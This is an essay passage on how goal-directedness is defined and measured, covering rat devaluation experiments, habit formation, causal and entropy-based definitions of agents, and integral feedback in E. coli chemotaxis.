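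Going to the food's location from a new starting point is better evidence of a goal than always turning right, but it doesn't show that the rat knows what its movements achieve. The rat might head for a landmark near the food much as the chicks headed for the cup, and we would have to put it in a looking-glass maze to find out whether it could do anything else.

Rats occasionally find a new means by themselves. *Principles of Animal Psychology* (Maier, 1964) reproduces photographs of a rat that had learned to leave an enclosure to reach its food but was reluctant to eat in the open. It moved the dish over the wall into the enclosure. This is more like James's Romeo than like the iron filings, although this is only one case.

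### Spoiling the food

So far the goal has stayed the same while the means changed. Fulda's second counterfactual says what would happen if the goal changed, and psychologists test something close to it by *outcome devaluation*. Christopher Adams and Dickinson published the classic experiment in 1981. It works as follows:

1. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for one kind of food pellet. It also gets another kind for free.
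2. With the lever out of reach, the rat eats one of the two kinds and then has an injection that makes it feel sick. After a few repetitions it will no longer eat that kind.
3. The lever returns, but pressing it now produces nothing.

Rats pressed the lever less if they had come to dislike the pellets they used to work for than if they had come to dislike the free ones. Both groups had been sick equally often, so sickness in general can't explain the difference.

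The third step matters because the lever no longer delivers pellets. If it still delivered the spoiled ones, a rat might stop pressing because pressing now had nasty results. Without pellets, the rat has never had a bad one follow a press, so it can rely only on what it learned before, first that pressing brings these pellets and later that they are bad.

The method also helps with Scheffler's cat, which crouches at the mousehole and catches nothing. We could make the cat averse to mice and see whether it still crouched there, then do the same with cream. The results would be evidence of whether it was waiting for a mouse or for cream, even if neither ever appeared. It would be harder to distinguish a cat that wants a mouse from one that wants anything that smells like a mouse, because an aversion to mice would probably spread to anything that smells like them.

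In *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues trained hungry rats to press for pellets and then made them less hungry. In a test where pressing produced no food, the reduced hunger had no detectable effect on the rats' pressing unless they had previously eaten the pellets when they weren't hungry. Heyes and Dickinson describe a similar result for rats that went from hungry to thirsty. It seems that a rat has to find out what a food is worth to it in its new state before its pressing will change. This partly answers the worry that thirst alone could explain a change in an animal's behaviour, without any mention of a goal, because hunger or thirst alone didn't produce the change in these experiments. But what the rat has learned about the food is also a present state of the rat, so the explanation could still be an ordinary causal one.

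### From action to habit

Dickinson reported in 1985 that devaluing the food reduced lever pressing in rats with limited training but not in rats with extended training, which kept pressing for food they would no longer eat. Although the movement can be the same in both cases, he called the first kind of pressing a purposive action and the second a habit, which the sight of the lever triggers whatever the food is now worth.

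Repetition itself does not seem to turn an action into a habit. Dickinson proposes that an overtrained rat presses so steadily that it no longer experiences what happens when it presses more or less. In support, he found that rats also became insensitive after limited training if the experimenters made the rate of reward depend little on the rate of pressing.

A habit of this kind is awkward for some of the philosophers' definitions. The overtrained rat presses because pressing has brought it food, so Larry Wright's formula seems to count the pressing as directed at food, at least if we read the formula in terms of past results, as Millikan would. By the psychologists' devaluation test, the pressing is no longer directed at food, because the test depends on what the rat would do now if the food were bad, whatever pressing has brought it in the past.

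### Pressing that makes no difference

The other standard test, *contingency degradation*, leaves the value of the food alone and changes whether the rat has to do anything to get it. *Action-Outcome Knowledge Dissociates From Behavior in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Following Contingency Degradation* gives the usual measure of how much an action contributes to an outcome:

ΔP = P(outcome, given the action) − P(outcome, given no action)

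An experiment on rats, *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure*, shows how researchers bring ΔP down to zero. One lever produced grain pellets and another produced chocolate ones, in separate sessions. The experimenters divided each session into seconds. In any second with a press, the rat had a 1 in 20 chance of a pellet. They then began to give one kind of pellet for free, also with a 1 in 20 chance, in every second *without* a press. If the free pellets were grain, the chances were as follows:

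| Lever | Chance of its pellet in a second with a press | Chance in a second without a press | ΔP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grain | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Chocolate | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |

With free grain available, a rat that wants grain does just as well by sitting still, although pressing is followed by grain as often as before. If rats learned only from how often a reward follows a response, the free grain should not affect pressing on the grain lever in particular. A rat sensitive to what its pressing *achieves* should press the grain lever less than the chocolate one. The rat gets free grain in both kinds of session, so a difference between the levers can't be due simply to a full stomach.

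Psychologists use the tests together as their criterion of goal-directed action. *Translational studies of goal-directed action as a framework for classifying deficits* describes such an action as combining knowledge of its effects with the value of the outcome. Heyes and Dickinson call these two parts the belief criterion and the desire criterion.

An animal can meet one without the other. If a food had made Hershberger's chicks ill, they would presumably have stopped running after it, so they might well meet the desire criterion. But most of them failed to learn that running after the cup drove it away. A torpedo doesn't meet even the desire criterion, since nothing it could undergo on the way would make it stop treating ships as targets. The criterion is therefore much narrower than plasticity and persistence, which chicks and torpedoes both have.

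### Are the habits real?

Whether training turns actions into habits has become controversial, especially for people. *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* (2024) describes the effect as repeatedly replicated in both animals and humans. But de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, reported five failed attempts to induce habits experimentally in people. Training doesn't always produce habits in rats either. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats* (2022), rats still pressed less for alcohol after being given some beforehand, even after at least a hundred training sessions. Some individuals became less sensitive to this over time, and others became more sensitive.

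Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues reported the best-known positive result in people. Their participants pressed keys to earn two snacks, then ate one of them until they were sick of it. People with one day of training then pressed less for that snack, while people with three days did not. Three later studies failed to reproduce this difference. In two of them, most participants in both groups kept pressing, and the researchers concluded that one day was enough to form a habit.

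Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suggest a simpler explanation, that many of these people still wanted the food. They didn't have to eat it on the spot and could take it home for later, or they might have thought that earning more would count as doing well. To rule this out, the researchers replaced snacks with money and devalued one outcome by turning it into a loss. Of 107 students, 55 had one day of training and 52 had three. The amount of training made no difference, and most people in both groups stopped pressing for the loss. Those who carried on tended to be the ones for whom the devaluation had been less effective, including some who had misunderstood the instructions. A reanalysis of two of the earlier studies also found that whether people stopped pressing depended on how effective the devaluation had been.

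As with the cheetah that runs straight on when the gazelle turns, we can explain a person who keeps pressing for a snack they are full of in two ways. They may be pressing from habit, or they may have a goal the experimenter hasn't thought of. Researchers identify a habit when behaviour doesn't change, so they need to be sure that they did change the goal. Heyes and Dickinson accept that an unchanged response may mean only that the experimenter manipulated the wrong thing, and they defend their criteria as useful in practice rather than logically conclusive.

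People can still act from habit. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues cite experiments in which people fell back on an old response when they had to respond very quickly, but did what their goal required when they had a fraction of a second longer.

Results like these make it harder to sort behaviour into two kinds. *Binary Theorizing Does Not Account for Action Control* (2019) criticises the division itself, including its most recent version. This version contrasts a *model-based* system, which predicts what each action would lead to, with a *model-free* one, which relies on stored values for actions that have been rewarded before. The article argues that there is no coherent theory of how the two systems work and interact. Even if this is right, we can still use how much devaluation reduces pressing to describe how sensitive a rat is to the value of its food, without assigning each press to a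 system.

### Does the rat represent the food?

Many psychologists think a rat that passes both tests has an inner representation of the food and of how to get it. The best argument for this comes from the devaluation experiment. On Hull's theory, the pellets merely strengthen a connection between seeing the lever and pressing it. That connection would be the same whichever kind of pellet had strengthened it, so making the rats dislike that kind later could not weaken it. But the rats did press less, so something in them must have linked the lever with those pellets in particular.

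Heyes and Dickinson add that an animal's success in its natural surroundings is poor evidence that it has beliefs and desires. Evolution can make behaviour such as approaching food look rational in normal circumstances even when no reasoning produces it. They therefore want tests in unnatural situations, where a response that normally works stops working.

However, everything the experimenters observed was behaviour. We can state the results as counterfactuals, for example that the rat would press less if the pellets made it sick or if they came for free. Someone who thinks that having a goal consists in such a pattern could accept all of these experiments. In *GOALIATH*, his 2021 theory of goal-directed behaviour, Bernhard Hommel finds "unnecessary theoretical overhead" in the belief and desire criteria, and also in the definition of goals as internal representations of desired states. Ramnerö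 and Törneke (2014), in *On Having a Goal*, go further and analyse even a person's having a goal as a kind of verbal behaviour. Their analysis doesn't help explain the behaviour of rats, but it shows that a behavioural reading is available even for people, whose goals seem most obviously to involve representation.

The behavioural reading doesn't explain why one rat has the pattern and another lacks it. *Coordination of Actions and Habits in the Medial Prefrontal Cortex of Rats* (2003) provides some evidence about this. Rats with damage to the prelimbic area of the frontal cortex were insensitive to the value of their food even after limited training, when normal rats are sensitive to it. So the pattern depends on particular brain structures. But a structure can be necessary for a pattern without representing anything, as a torpedo's rudder is necessary for its steering.

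If the rat does represent the food, it need not have anything like a human belief. Hurley's *Making sense of animals* proposes that animals can occupy "islands of practical rationality", where they have reasons for acting that are tied to a specific context and can't be used elsewhere. This fits the experiments fairly well. A rat may take account of what a lever does and what a pellet is worth, but be unable to do the same for anything outside the box.

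A representation also isn't enough by itself to make behaviour follow a goal. The study of obsessive-compulsive disorder used contingency degradation and compared how people responded with how much they thought their responses achieved. People with the disorder could know how much difference an action made without adjusting their behaviour to match.

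## A mouse on an icy floor: a causal definition of an agent

Psychologists test whether a rat has a goal by changing what its actions achieve. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses the same idea to define an agent as, roughly, a system that would change its policy (its rule for what to do in each situation) if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets a price to maximise its profit is an agent, because it would charge something else if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

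This is close to Fulda's first counterfactual, that the cheetah would have done something else if its goal had required it. But Kenton and colleagues also give a procedure for finding out which parts of a system are decisions and which are goals.

### Changing the ice and the cheese

Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy. With probability *p* = 0.75 it ends up on the side it chose, and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability *q* = 0.9, and otherwise on the left. The model has three ordinary variables: the mouse's choice, its position and its reward (1 if it gets the cheese and 0 if not). The choice affects the position, which affects the reward.

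A mouse that chooses right gets the cheese if it doesn't slip and the cheese is on the right, or if it slips and the cheese is on the left:

chance of cheese = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70

If it chooses left, its chance is 0.30. The table shows how these chances change with the ice and the cheese.

| p (goes where it chose) | q (cheese on the right) | Chance if it chooses right | Chance if it chooses left | Best choice |
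|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.42 | right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |

Making the floor a little more slippery doesn't change the best choice, so a mouse that still chose to go right could still be an agent. The best choice does change if the cheese is moved, or if the floor usually sends the mouse in the opposite direction from the one it chose. Such a floor resembles Hershberger's runway, where chicks had to walk away from their food to reach it.

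Kenton and colleagues give each ordinary variable a *mechanism variable*, which sets how that variable depends on the variables that directly affect it. The mechanism variable for the mouse's position is the slipperiness of the floor, *p*. For the reward it is the location of the cheese, *q*, and for the choice it is the mouse's policy. To change a mechanism, an experimenter applies the same change to every trial and gives the mouse time to learn. Pushing the mouse left on a single trial changes only its position.

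To find out whether one variable affects another, we hold all the others fixed, vary the first and see whether the second changes. If the mouse starts choosing left when we move the cheese, we draw an arrow from the cheese's location to the mouse's policy. If its choice also changes when we change the ice, we draw another arrow from the ice to the policy. The resulting diagram is a *mechanised causal graph*.

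These arrows can summarise an ordinary causal process, even though they seem to run backwards in time because the mouse chooses before it gets the cheese. Kenton and colleagues show this with an example of repeated choices. The location of the cheese affects what the mouse gets on early trials, which affects what it chooses later, so no future event has to cause the choice.

### Telling the means from the goal

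The policy responds to both the ice and the cheese, so we need further tests to tell which one concerns the goal. Suppose the mouse gets cheese on half the trials no matter where it ends up. Its position then makes no difference to its reward, so it should stop adapting to the ice. This would show that it cared about its position only as a means to the cheese. We can't test the reward in the same way, because nothing in the model depends on the reward.

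We also need to check that the policy responds to the cheese because of what the choice brings about. Suppose we slide the mouse to a random side whatever it chooses. It can no longer affect whether it gets the cheese, so it should stop changing its policy when we move the cheese.

Kenton and colleagues call an arrow *terminal* if it passes both tests. Here, only the arrow from the location of the cheese to the policy does. They label the choice, at the arrow's receiving end, as a decision, and the reward, at its other end, as what the decision is for. The position gets neither label.

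They prove that this procedure gives the right labels under some assumptions. For example, every agent must do what is best for it under every intervention, and must not switch between equally good policies for no reason. They also assume that only decisions have mechanisms that respond in the terminal way. If the stronger assumptions fail, the procedure may label something as a decision when it isn't one.

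This improves on the behavioural definitions. The tests are stated in terms of interventions and their results, not goals, and they seem to exclude the marble in the bowl. We can change how the marble rolls by reshaping the bowl, but that acts directly on the marble's movement. If we changed only what happened once the marble reached the bottom, it would roll there just as before.

The procedure still has a version of the "other things equal" problem, because the mouse has to be *aware* of each change. Repeated trials make this condition more precise, but we still have no rule for how many are enough. We could say that the chicks that kept failing lacked the goal, or that they had not yet learned what it required.

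### Which system adapts?

If someone changed a thermostat's heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold. Because it doesn't adapt to the change, the thermostat by itself isn't an agent on this definition. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat *together with the process that created it* as an agent. They say the same about most systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which rewards shape a policy. The training process would produce a different policy in a different environment, but the finished policy usually stays fixed.

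They regard this as an insight, because simple agents may owe much of their goal-directedness to whatever made them. But whether something counts as an agent then depends heavily on where we draw the boundary of the system. Suppose a plumber chose the rock to block the pipe. The plumber would have chosen a bigger rock for a wider pipe, so the rock and the plumber's choice together would count as an agent. This seems reasonable as a claim about the plumber, but it doesn't add to our understanding of the rock.

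The labels also depend on which variables the model includes. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a designer's blueprint for a thermometer, the thermometer built from it, and whether its readings are correct.

| Variables in the model | Labelled as the decision | Labelled as the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, thermometer, correctness | Blueprint | Correctness |
| Thermometer, correctness | Thermometer | Correctness |
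| Blueprint, thermometer | Blueprint | Thermometer |

Similarly, if we added relief from hunger to the model of the mouse, the cheese might turn out to be only a means. We can therefore use the procedure to choose between Scheffler's candidate goals only if the model includes them.

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that agency in general depends on a *reference frame*, a set of prior commitments such as where to draw the system's boundary, and that the choice of frame is arbitrary. The thermometer example supports the dependence better than the arbitrariness, because the three models answer different questions, and once we have chosen one, the experiments determine the labels.

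We can't turn just any collection of things into an agent by choosing coarser variables to describe it. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) uses mechanised models to study when we can treat a group of variables as a single agent. It proves that a coarser description can't produce a non-trivial agent from parts whose mechanisms are independent of one another, provided the description keeps the relevant detail about what directly affects those parts.

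A more basic difficulty is deciding what to call a mechanism. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) points out that we can represent the same causal facts with or without mechanism variables. Suppose the cheese changes sides from trial to trial, and the mouse sees it and goes to it. The procedure finds an agent if we treat the cheese's location as a mechanism, but not if we treat it as an ordinary variable that the mouse observes, even though the mouse behaves the same way in both cases.

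### How well a goal predicts behaviour

MacDermott and colleagues avoid this difficulty by using ordinary causal models, and they give a degree instead of a yes-or-no answer. They follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who thought we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict it. Their measure compares two predictions of a system's behaviour. One treats all its options as equally likely. The other assumes the system serves a given *utility function*, which assigns a number to each outcome, such as +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.

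An agent may serve a utility function badly, so they consider every level of success it could achieve. For each level, they find the most random policy that achieves it, in order to assume as little else as possible. They then use whichever of these policies best predicts the actual behaviour. The score is the *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG:

MEG(π) = max over m of E_π [ Σ ( log m(d | s) − log(1/n) ) ]

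Here π is the system's actual policy, and *m* is one of the most-random policies. The sum is over the system's decisions. For each decision, *d* is what the system does, *s* is what it observes and *n* is the number of options. E_π means the average over what the system actually does.

Suppose the cheese is equally often on the left and on the right, and a mouse that can see it goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. There are no slips. The best prediction also gives an 80 per cent chance of going towards the cheese, so with natural logarithms:

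MEG = 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 − log 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

A mouse that chose at random would score 0, and one that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options.

But the score depends on the conditions in which we observe the system. A clockwork mouse that can only roll right scores 0 if the cheese is on each side equally often. On the original icy floor, where the cheese is usually on the right, it scores 0.69 because rolling right is the single best policy. MacDermott and colleagues recognise this kind of weakness and suggest also applying the measure to behaviour under interventions, which would bring it closer to Kenton and colleagues' test.

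One of their experiments shows that the measure can also favour the wrong goal. They used a small grid with a cliff along one edge, and worked out the best policy for reaching a goal region of one to four squares. The policy scored 37.8 for the true goal when the region was one square but 18.9 when it was four, because reaching an easy goal is weaker evidence that the system was trying to reach it. But the utility function that best predicted the four-square policy scored about 35. The policy headed for the nearest squares, so a goal limited to those squares predicted it better than the true goal did. This resembles the case of the hawk, which catches one bat when any bat would do.

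Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, raise the same problem by asking whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. They also imagine a grid with no cheese. Every policy does equally well there, so a mouse searching for cheese scores 0, the same as one wandering about. They conclude that we can't measure goal-directedness objectively, and that a score measures only how well a formal model fits a system.

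This conclusion seems too strong. We could replace the piece of cheese with another, or feed the mouse first, and see whether its policy changed. We could also put some cheese in the empty grid. These experiments can distinguish between particular candidate goals, but they can't show that we have considered every candidate.

### A mouse that gets it wrong

A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, since its behaviour is just as predictable from the same utility function. MacDermott and colleagues note that we could make the score negative for any mouse that does worse than chance. This would distinguish the two mice, but we still could not tell whether the second mouse is bad at getting cheese or good at avoiding it.

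Kenton and colleagues' tests also can't identify a mouse that wants the cheese but has the wrong policy for getting it. Suppose a mouse chooses left when right is best, and switches to right when we move the cheese to the left. Its policy responds to the cheese's location as reliably as a successful mouse's policy does, so we would draw the same arrow. If we assume that agents always do what is best for them, we would have to conclude that this mouse wanted to avoid the cheese.

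We could add a standard by comparing what a system does with the best thing it could have done. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) does this for language models navigating a grid. The share of optimal moves fell steadily with distance from the goal, up to about 20 steps. But the researchers set the goal. If we had to infer it by assuming that the moves were optimal, no move could count as a mistake.

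### Predicting what an agent will do next

Even if we know an agent's goal and it always does what it believes is best, we may not be able to predict from its past behaviour what it would do in new circumstances. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) assume that an agent acts on a causal model of the world, and that this model correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the conditions where we have observed the agent. They also assume that we know how often each decision leads to each outcome in those conditions.

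Their example is an AI system that chooses between two treatments. Treatment 0 gives a good outcome in 40 per cent of patients, and treatment 1 in 60 per cent, so the system prefers treatment 1. Now suppose that everyone also takes a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at a level that only 40 per cent of patients had before. Two different causal models fit all the earlier data perfectly:

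| | Good outcomes with treatment 0 | Good outcomes with treatment 1 | The system chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the second drug, both models | 0.4 | 0.6 | treatment 1 |
| With the second drug, first model | 0.2 | 0.8 | treatment 1 |
| With the second drug, second model | 0.8 | 0.4 | treatment 0 |

The models disagree because the data don't show how the other 60 per cent of patients would respond if their blood pressure changed. Among the 40 per cent who already had the new level, treatment 0 worked for half and treatment 1 for all, which contributes 0.2 and 0.4 to their respective overall success rates. Either treatment might work for none of the other patients, all of them, or any share in between, so the system could expect treatment 0 to succeed at any rate from 0.2 to 0.8, and treatment 1 at any rate from 0.4 to 1. These ranges overlap, so we can't rule out either choice.

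Bellot and colleagues prove a general version of this. When an intervention fixes a variable at a known value, we can rule out a decision if and only if some alternative would be better according to every model that fits the data. Ruling out a decision is easier if the new value was already common. For example, if 90 per cent of patients had already had the new blood pressure, each range would be only 0.1 wide. Observing the agent in more environments can also narrow the ranges. But if the agent learns only that something about a variable will change, and we don't know how, we can never rule out any decision.

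These results show that a complete record of an agent's behaviour in one set of conditions, even together with its goal, may not determine what it would do in others. That also depends on what the agent believes its actions would achieve. The results don't show that there is no fact about what the agent would do, since we could give patients the second drug and see which treatment the system chose.

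The problem is worse if we don't know the goal either. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey of open problems for mathematicians, notes that the same behaviour fits many pairings of a goal with a model of the world. For example, a mouse that goes left may want the cheese and believe it is on the left, or want to avoid it and believe it is on the right. We can't recover both the goal and the model from behaviour without further assumptions.

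We can learn much more about an agent that will pursue whatever goal we give it. *Math for AI safety* describes a proof by Richens, Everitt and David Abel that if such an agent is competent at a wide enough range of many-step goals, we can work out from its policy how likely each action is to lead to each result in its environment. The possible error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where *n* is the number of steps, so quadrupling the number of steps halves the error. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends this kind of result to agents that can't observe everything around them.

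The agent must be competent at the relevant goals, because otherwise we can construct a false model of its environment that would explain the same policy, as *World Models in Pieces* (2026) proves. These methods also depend on giving the agent one goal after another and observing what it does. An experimenter can make a rat dislike a food, or make a falcon hungry, but can't assign either animal an arbitrary series of goals.

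## A bacterium in a sugar gradient: whether the mechanism explains the pattern

Biologists have identified the proteins that control how the bacterium *Escherichia coli* swims, and they know a lot about how those proteins interact. We can therefore start from the mechanism, whereas with a system we can't look inside, we have to infer what it would do from what it has done. This makes *E. coli* a good case for asking whether a goal explains anything that the mechanism doesn't.

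*E. coli* swims in fairly straight *runs* interrupted by *tumbles*, each of which leaves it facing a random direction. It can't aim at a source of sugar, but it can detect whether the concentration is rising or falling as it swims, and it tumbles less often when it rises. Runs up a sugar gradient therefore last longer than runs down, so on average the cell moves towards higher concentrations. Biologists call this *chemotaxis*.

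If an experimenter adds sugar evenly throughout the liquid, the cell tumbles less for a while and then returns to its earlier rate, although the sugar is still there. This return is called *adaptation*. *Evolutionary Stability of Small Molecular Regulatory Networks That Exhibit Near-Perfect Adaptation* compares it with the way we stop noticing an odour that someone just entering the room will smell. Without adaptation, a cell in a rich solution would hardly tumble and could not respond to a further rise in sugar.

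The cell's receptors switch between an active and an inactive state, and active receptors send the signal to tumble. Sugar makes receptors less likely to be active, while small chemical tags called methyl groups have the opposite effect. An enzyme called CheR adds these tags and another called CheB removes them, so after a rise in sugar the receptors gain tags until their activity returns to its earlier level.

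### Changing the proteins

Early models of this network adapted only if the reaction rates had exactly the right values. Barkai and Leibler (1997), in *Robustness in simple biochemical networks*, proposed a model that didn't need such fine-tuning. They started with a simulated network that adapted almost perfectly, and randomly raised or lowered all its reaction rates and protein concentrations by a factor of two. More than 80 per cent of the altered networks still came within 15 per cent of perfect adaptation. Changing a single reaction rate by several orders of magnitude usually had little effect.

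Other properties were less stable. The original network took about ten minutes to adapt, and the altered ones often took much more or much less time. The resting level of activity also depended on how much of each enzyme the cell had.

Alon, Surette and colleagues (1999), in *Robustness in bacterial chemotaxis*, tested this in living *E. coli* by systematically changing the concentrations of the network's proteins. The cells' resting behaviour and adaptation time varied strongly, but the precision of adaptation (how closely a cell returns to its own earlier rate) did not.

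Unaltered cells already provided some evidence for this pattern. Barkai and Leibler point out that genetically identical bacteria differ considerably in their resting tumbling rates and adaptation times, yet they all adapt. A cell has so few molecules of some proteins, such as CheR, that the number varies by chance from one cell to the next. If adaptation needed exactly the right number, many cells would fail to adapt.

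### Why the cell returns to its resting rate

A much simpler system shows how this is possible. Let *u* be how strongly the surroundings push the cell towards tumbling, which goes up when sugar disappears. Let *x* be the compensation the cell has built up, which corresponds to removing methyl groups. The cell's tumbling activity *y* is the difference between them, and *x* changes whenever *y* is not at its resting value of 1:

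y = u − x

dx/dt = 0.5(y − 1)

Suppose the cell is at rest, with *u* = 3 and *x* = 2. Someone then removes sugar and *u* jumps to 5.

| Time since the jump | u | x | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| just before | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 0 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 | 5 | 2.79 | 2.21 |
| 2 | 5 | 3.26 | 1.74 |
| 4 | 5 | 3.73 | 1.27 |
| 8 | 5 | 3.96 | 1.04 |

The activity jumps from 1 to 3 and then returns to 1 as *x* rises from 2 to 4. It has to return to 1 because *x* stops changing only when *y* = 1, whatever the value of *u*. Engineers call this *integral feedback*, because the change in *x* is proportional to the error, *y* − 1, added up (integrated) over time.

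We can now see why precision is robust when other properties are not. If we replace 0.5 with 0.25, the cell takes twice as long to adapt but returns to the same resting rate. If we replace the resting value of 1 with 2, the resting rate changes, but the cell returns to the new rate just as precisely.

In the simplest version of Barkai and Leibler's mechanism, CheR works at a constant rate V_R, while CheB acts only on active receptors and can work no faster than V_B. The two enzymes balance when the activity A is:

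A = K × V_R / (V_B − V_R)

Here K is the activity at which CheB works at half its top speed. If K and V_R are 1 and V_B is 2, the resting activity is 1. If extra CheR raises V_R to 1.5, the resting activity rises to 3. But the amount of sugar doesn't appear in the formula, so the cell with extra CheR still returns to its own resting level after any change in sugar.

Yi, Huang and colleagues argued in *Robust perfect adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis through integral feedback control* (2000) that a system must have some form of integral feedback if it is to adapt perfectly and robustly. The reasoning is simplest for linear systems, in which every rate of change is a weighted sum of the system's variables and its input. Suppose such a system is stable, and its output responds to a change in the input but then returns to exactly the same value for every constant input. Then some weighted sum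 of the internal variables changes at a rate proportional to the output's distance from that value, as *x* does.

The word "exactly" is important here, since near-perfect adaptation may be good enough for a living cell. Some systems also adapt in other ways. *Transient dynamic phenotypes as criteria for model discrimination* mentions the *incoherent feed-forward loop*, in which the input drives both the response and the compensation for it. In our example, *x* would follow the surroundings directly:

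dx/dt = 0.5(u − 1 − x)

Since *y* = *u* − *x*, this is the same equation as before, and the two cells respond identically to any change in sugar. But suppose a mutation makes both cells 20 per cent more sensitive, so that *y* = 1.2*u* − *x*, while *x* still follows *y* in one cell and *u* in the other.

| Surroundings | Where y settles with feedback | Where y settles with feed-forward |
|---|---|---|
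| u = 3 | 1 | 1.6 |
| u = 5 | 1 | 2 |

The feed-forward cell no longer adapts, because its compensation was correct only for its old sensitivity. We could distinguish the two cells only by changing something inside them, like the changes Alon and colleagues made, and not by giving them sugar and watching them swim.

The same equations explain how the cell climbs. Suppose that swimming up the gradient lowers *u* by 0.1 per unit of time. If the run lasts long enough, *x* comes to fall at the same rate, so 0.5(*y* − 1) = −0.1 and *y* = 0.8. On a run down the gradient, *y* is 1.2. If the length of a run is inversely proportional to *y*, runs up the gradient are 1.5 times as long as runs down it.

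But a cell needs more than a reliable return to rest to navigate well. In *Limits of Feedback Control in Bacterial Chemotaxis* (2014), Dufour, Fu and colleagues note that this return keeps the cell sensitive over a wide range of concentrations, but doesn't explain how other properties, such as the rate of adaptation, affect the cell's performance.

### What Fulda thinks is missing

Fulda uses a bacterium swimming up a glucose gradient to argue that a mechanism does not fully explain such behaviour. He grants that the mechanism explains how the cell produces its path, but he thinks it does not explain why the cell would have used another response from its repertoire if the pathway it used had failed or the surroundings had been different. He says we can explain this by the cell's goal of getting nourishment, together with its *affordances*, the features of its situation that help or hinder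 it.

He seems to be wrong about different surroundings. The equations specify what the cell would do if the sugar appeared suddenly, disappeared or increased in the opposite direction, and also what would happen if the cell had half as much of an enzyme. A description of the mechanism would leave out these counterfactuals only if it just listed the events that happened on one occasion, and biologists don't describe chemotaxis like that.

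A failed pathway is worse for Fulda. If a cell had no CheR, V_R would be 0, and so would the cell's resting activity, so it would run without tumbling. It would need to tumble to climb the gradient, but in this model it has no other way to tumble. We would have predicted from the goal alone that the cell would find an alternative. Fulda's "other things equal" allows for such exceptions, but we need to know the mechanism to identify them.

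Fulda makes a better point when he says that success is *incidental* to the mechanical explanation. The equations don't imply that sugar is food, and they would be just as true of a cell that climbed towards poison. To explain why the cell has a mechanism that usually brings it to food, we have to look beyond the equations, perhaps to a goal or to natural selection.

### The comparison with viscosity

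Fulda can also reply that *y* = *u* − *x* does not describe molecules. It leaves out nearly everything about them, and he thinks the best explanations often do. His main example is viscosity, a fluid's resistance to flowing. Honey, water and milk are made of different molecules, but physicists describe their flow with the same equations, which treat each fluid as continuous. He thinks agency is similar, because amoebae and cheetahs hunt in the same general way though their bodies are entirely different.

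He uses the comparison to distinguish two grades of naturalism, which are standards for counting something as part of the natural world:

- On the first, a thing must have a place in the physical causal order, and its concept must be indispensable to some scientific theory.
- The second adds that we must be able to define the thing by the underlying structure that produces it. Oxygen meets this standard because an atom is oxygen if and only if it has eight protons.

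Viscosity meets only the first, since no particular arrangement of molecules defines it. Fulda believes the first is enough for agency too. He therefore rejects the demand to define agency by an organism's internal organisation, a demand he attributes to theorists who identify an organism's goal with maintaining itself. He proposes describing agency first in terms of goals, repertoires and affordances, and only then looking for the physical organisation that makes it possible.

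This is a reasonable answer to anyone who thinks that all agents must be built alike. But physicists use viscosity because they can measure it and make predictions with it. A small ball that sinks slowly through one liquid will sink half as fast through another that is twice as viscous and equally dense, whatever their molecules are like. Fulda defines his concepts in terms of one another and gives no comparable way to measure them.

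The comparison also doesn't support his view that goals explain without causing, since Fulda himself says that viscosity plays a causal role.

Integral feedback may resemble viscosity more closely than agency does. *A biomolecular proportional integral controller based on feedback regulations of protein level* describes how to produce it by making the output control the production of a molecule that the cell breaks down at a constant rate. In *E. coli*, receptor activity instead controls the removal of methyl groups that CheR adds at a constant rate. The chemistry differs, but the structure is the same, and in both cases the output reliably returns to its steady value. We can state what these systems share without mentioning goals. Even "error" means only the distance from the value at which *x* stops changing.

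### Feedback and natural selection

James DiFrisco and Richard Gawne go further and argue in *Biological agency* (2025) that agency explains nothing in biology outside the psychology of humans and perhaps a few other animals. On their view, feedback mechanisms explain how organisms reach certain outcomes, and natural selection explains why they have mechanisms that reach useful ones. A bacterium's goals, they hold, are just the outcomes that helped its ancestors survive and reproduce.

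They also discuss how *E. coli* switches to digesting lactose when there is plenty of it and little glucose. We could call this a decision, but they prefer to call it *multistability*, meaning that a system has several stable states and can move between them. Some chemical reactions in a dish are multistable too, so if switching were enough for agency, we would have to count these reactions as agents.

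They also object to defining goals by persistence and plasticity. Multicellular organisms reliably end up dead, from many starting points and after many disturbances, but it would be odd to call death their goal. Living things also tend to end up on the ground because of gravity. If that makes the ground their goal, it should be the goal of stones too.

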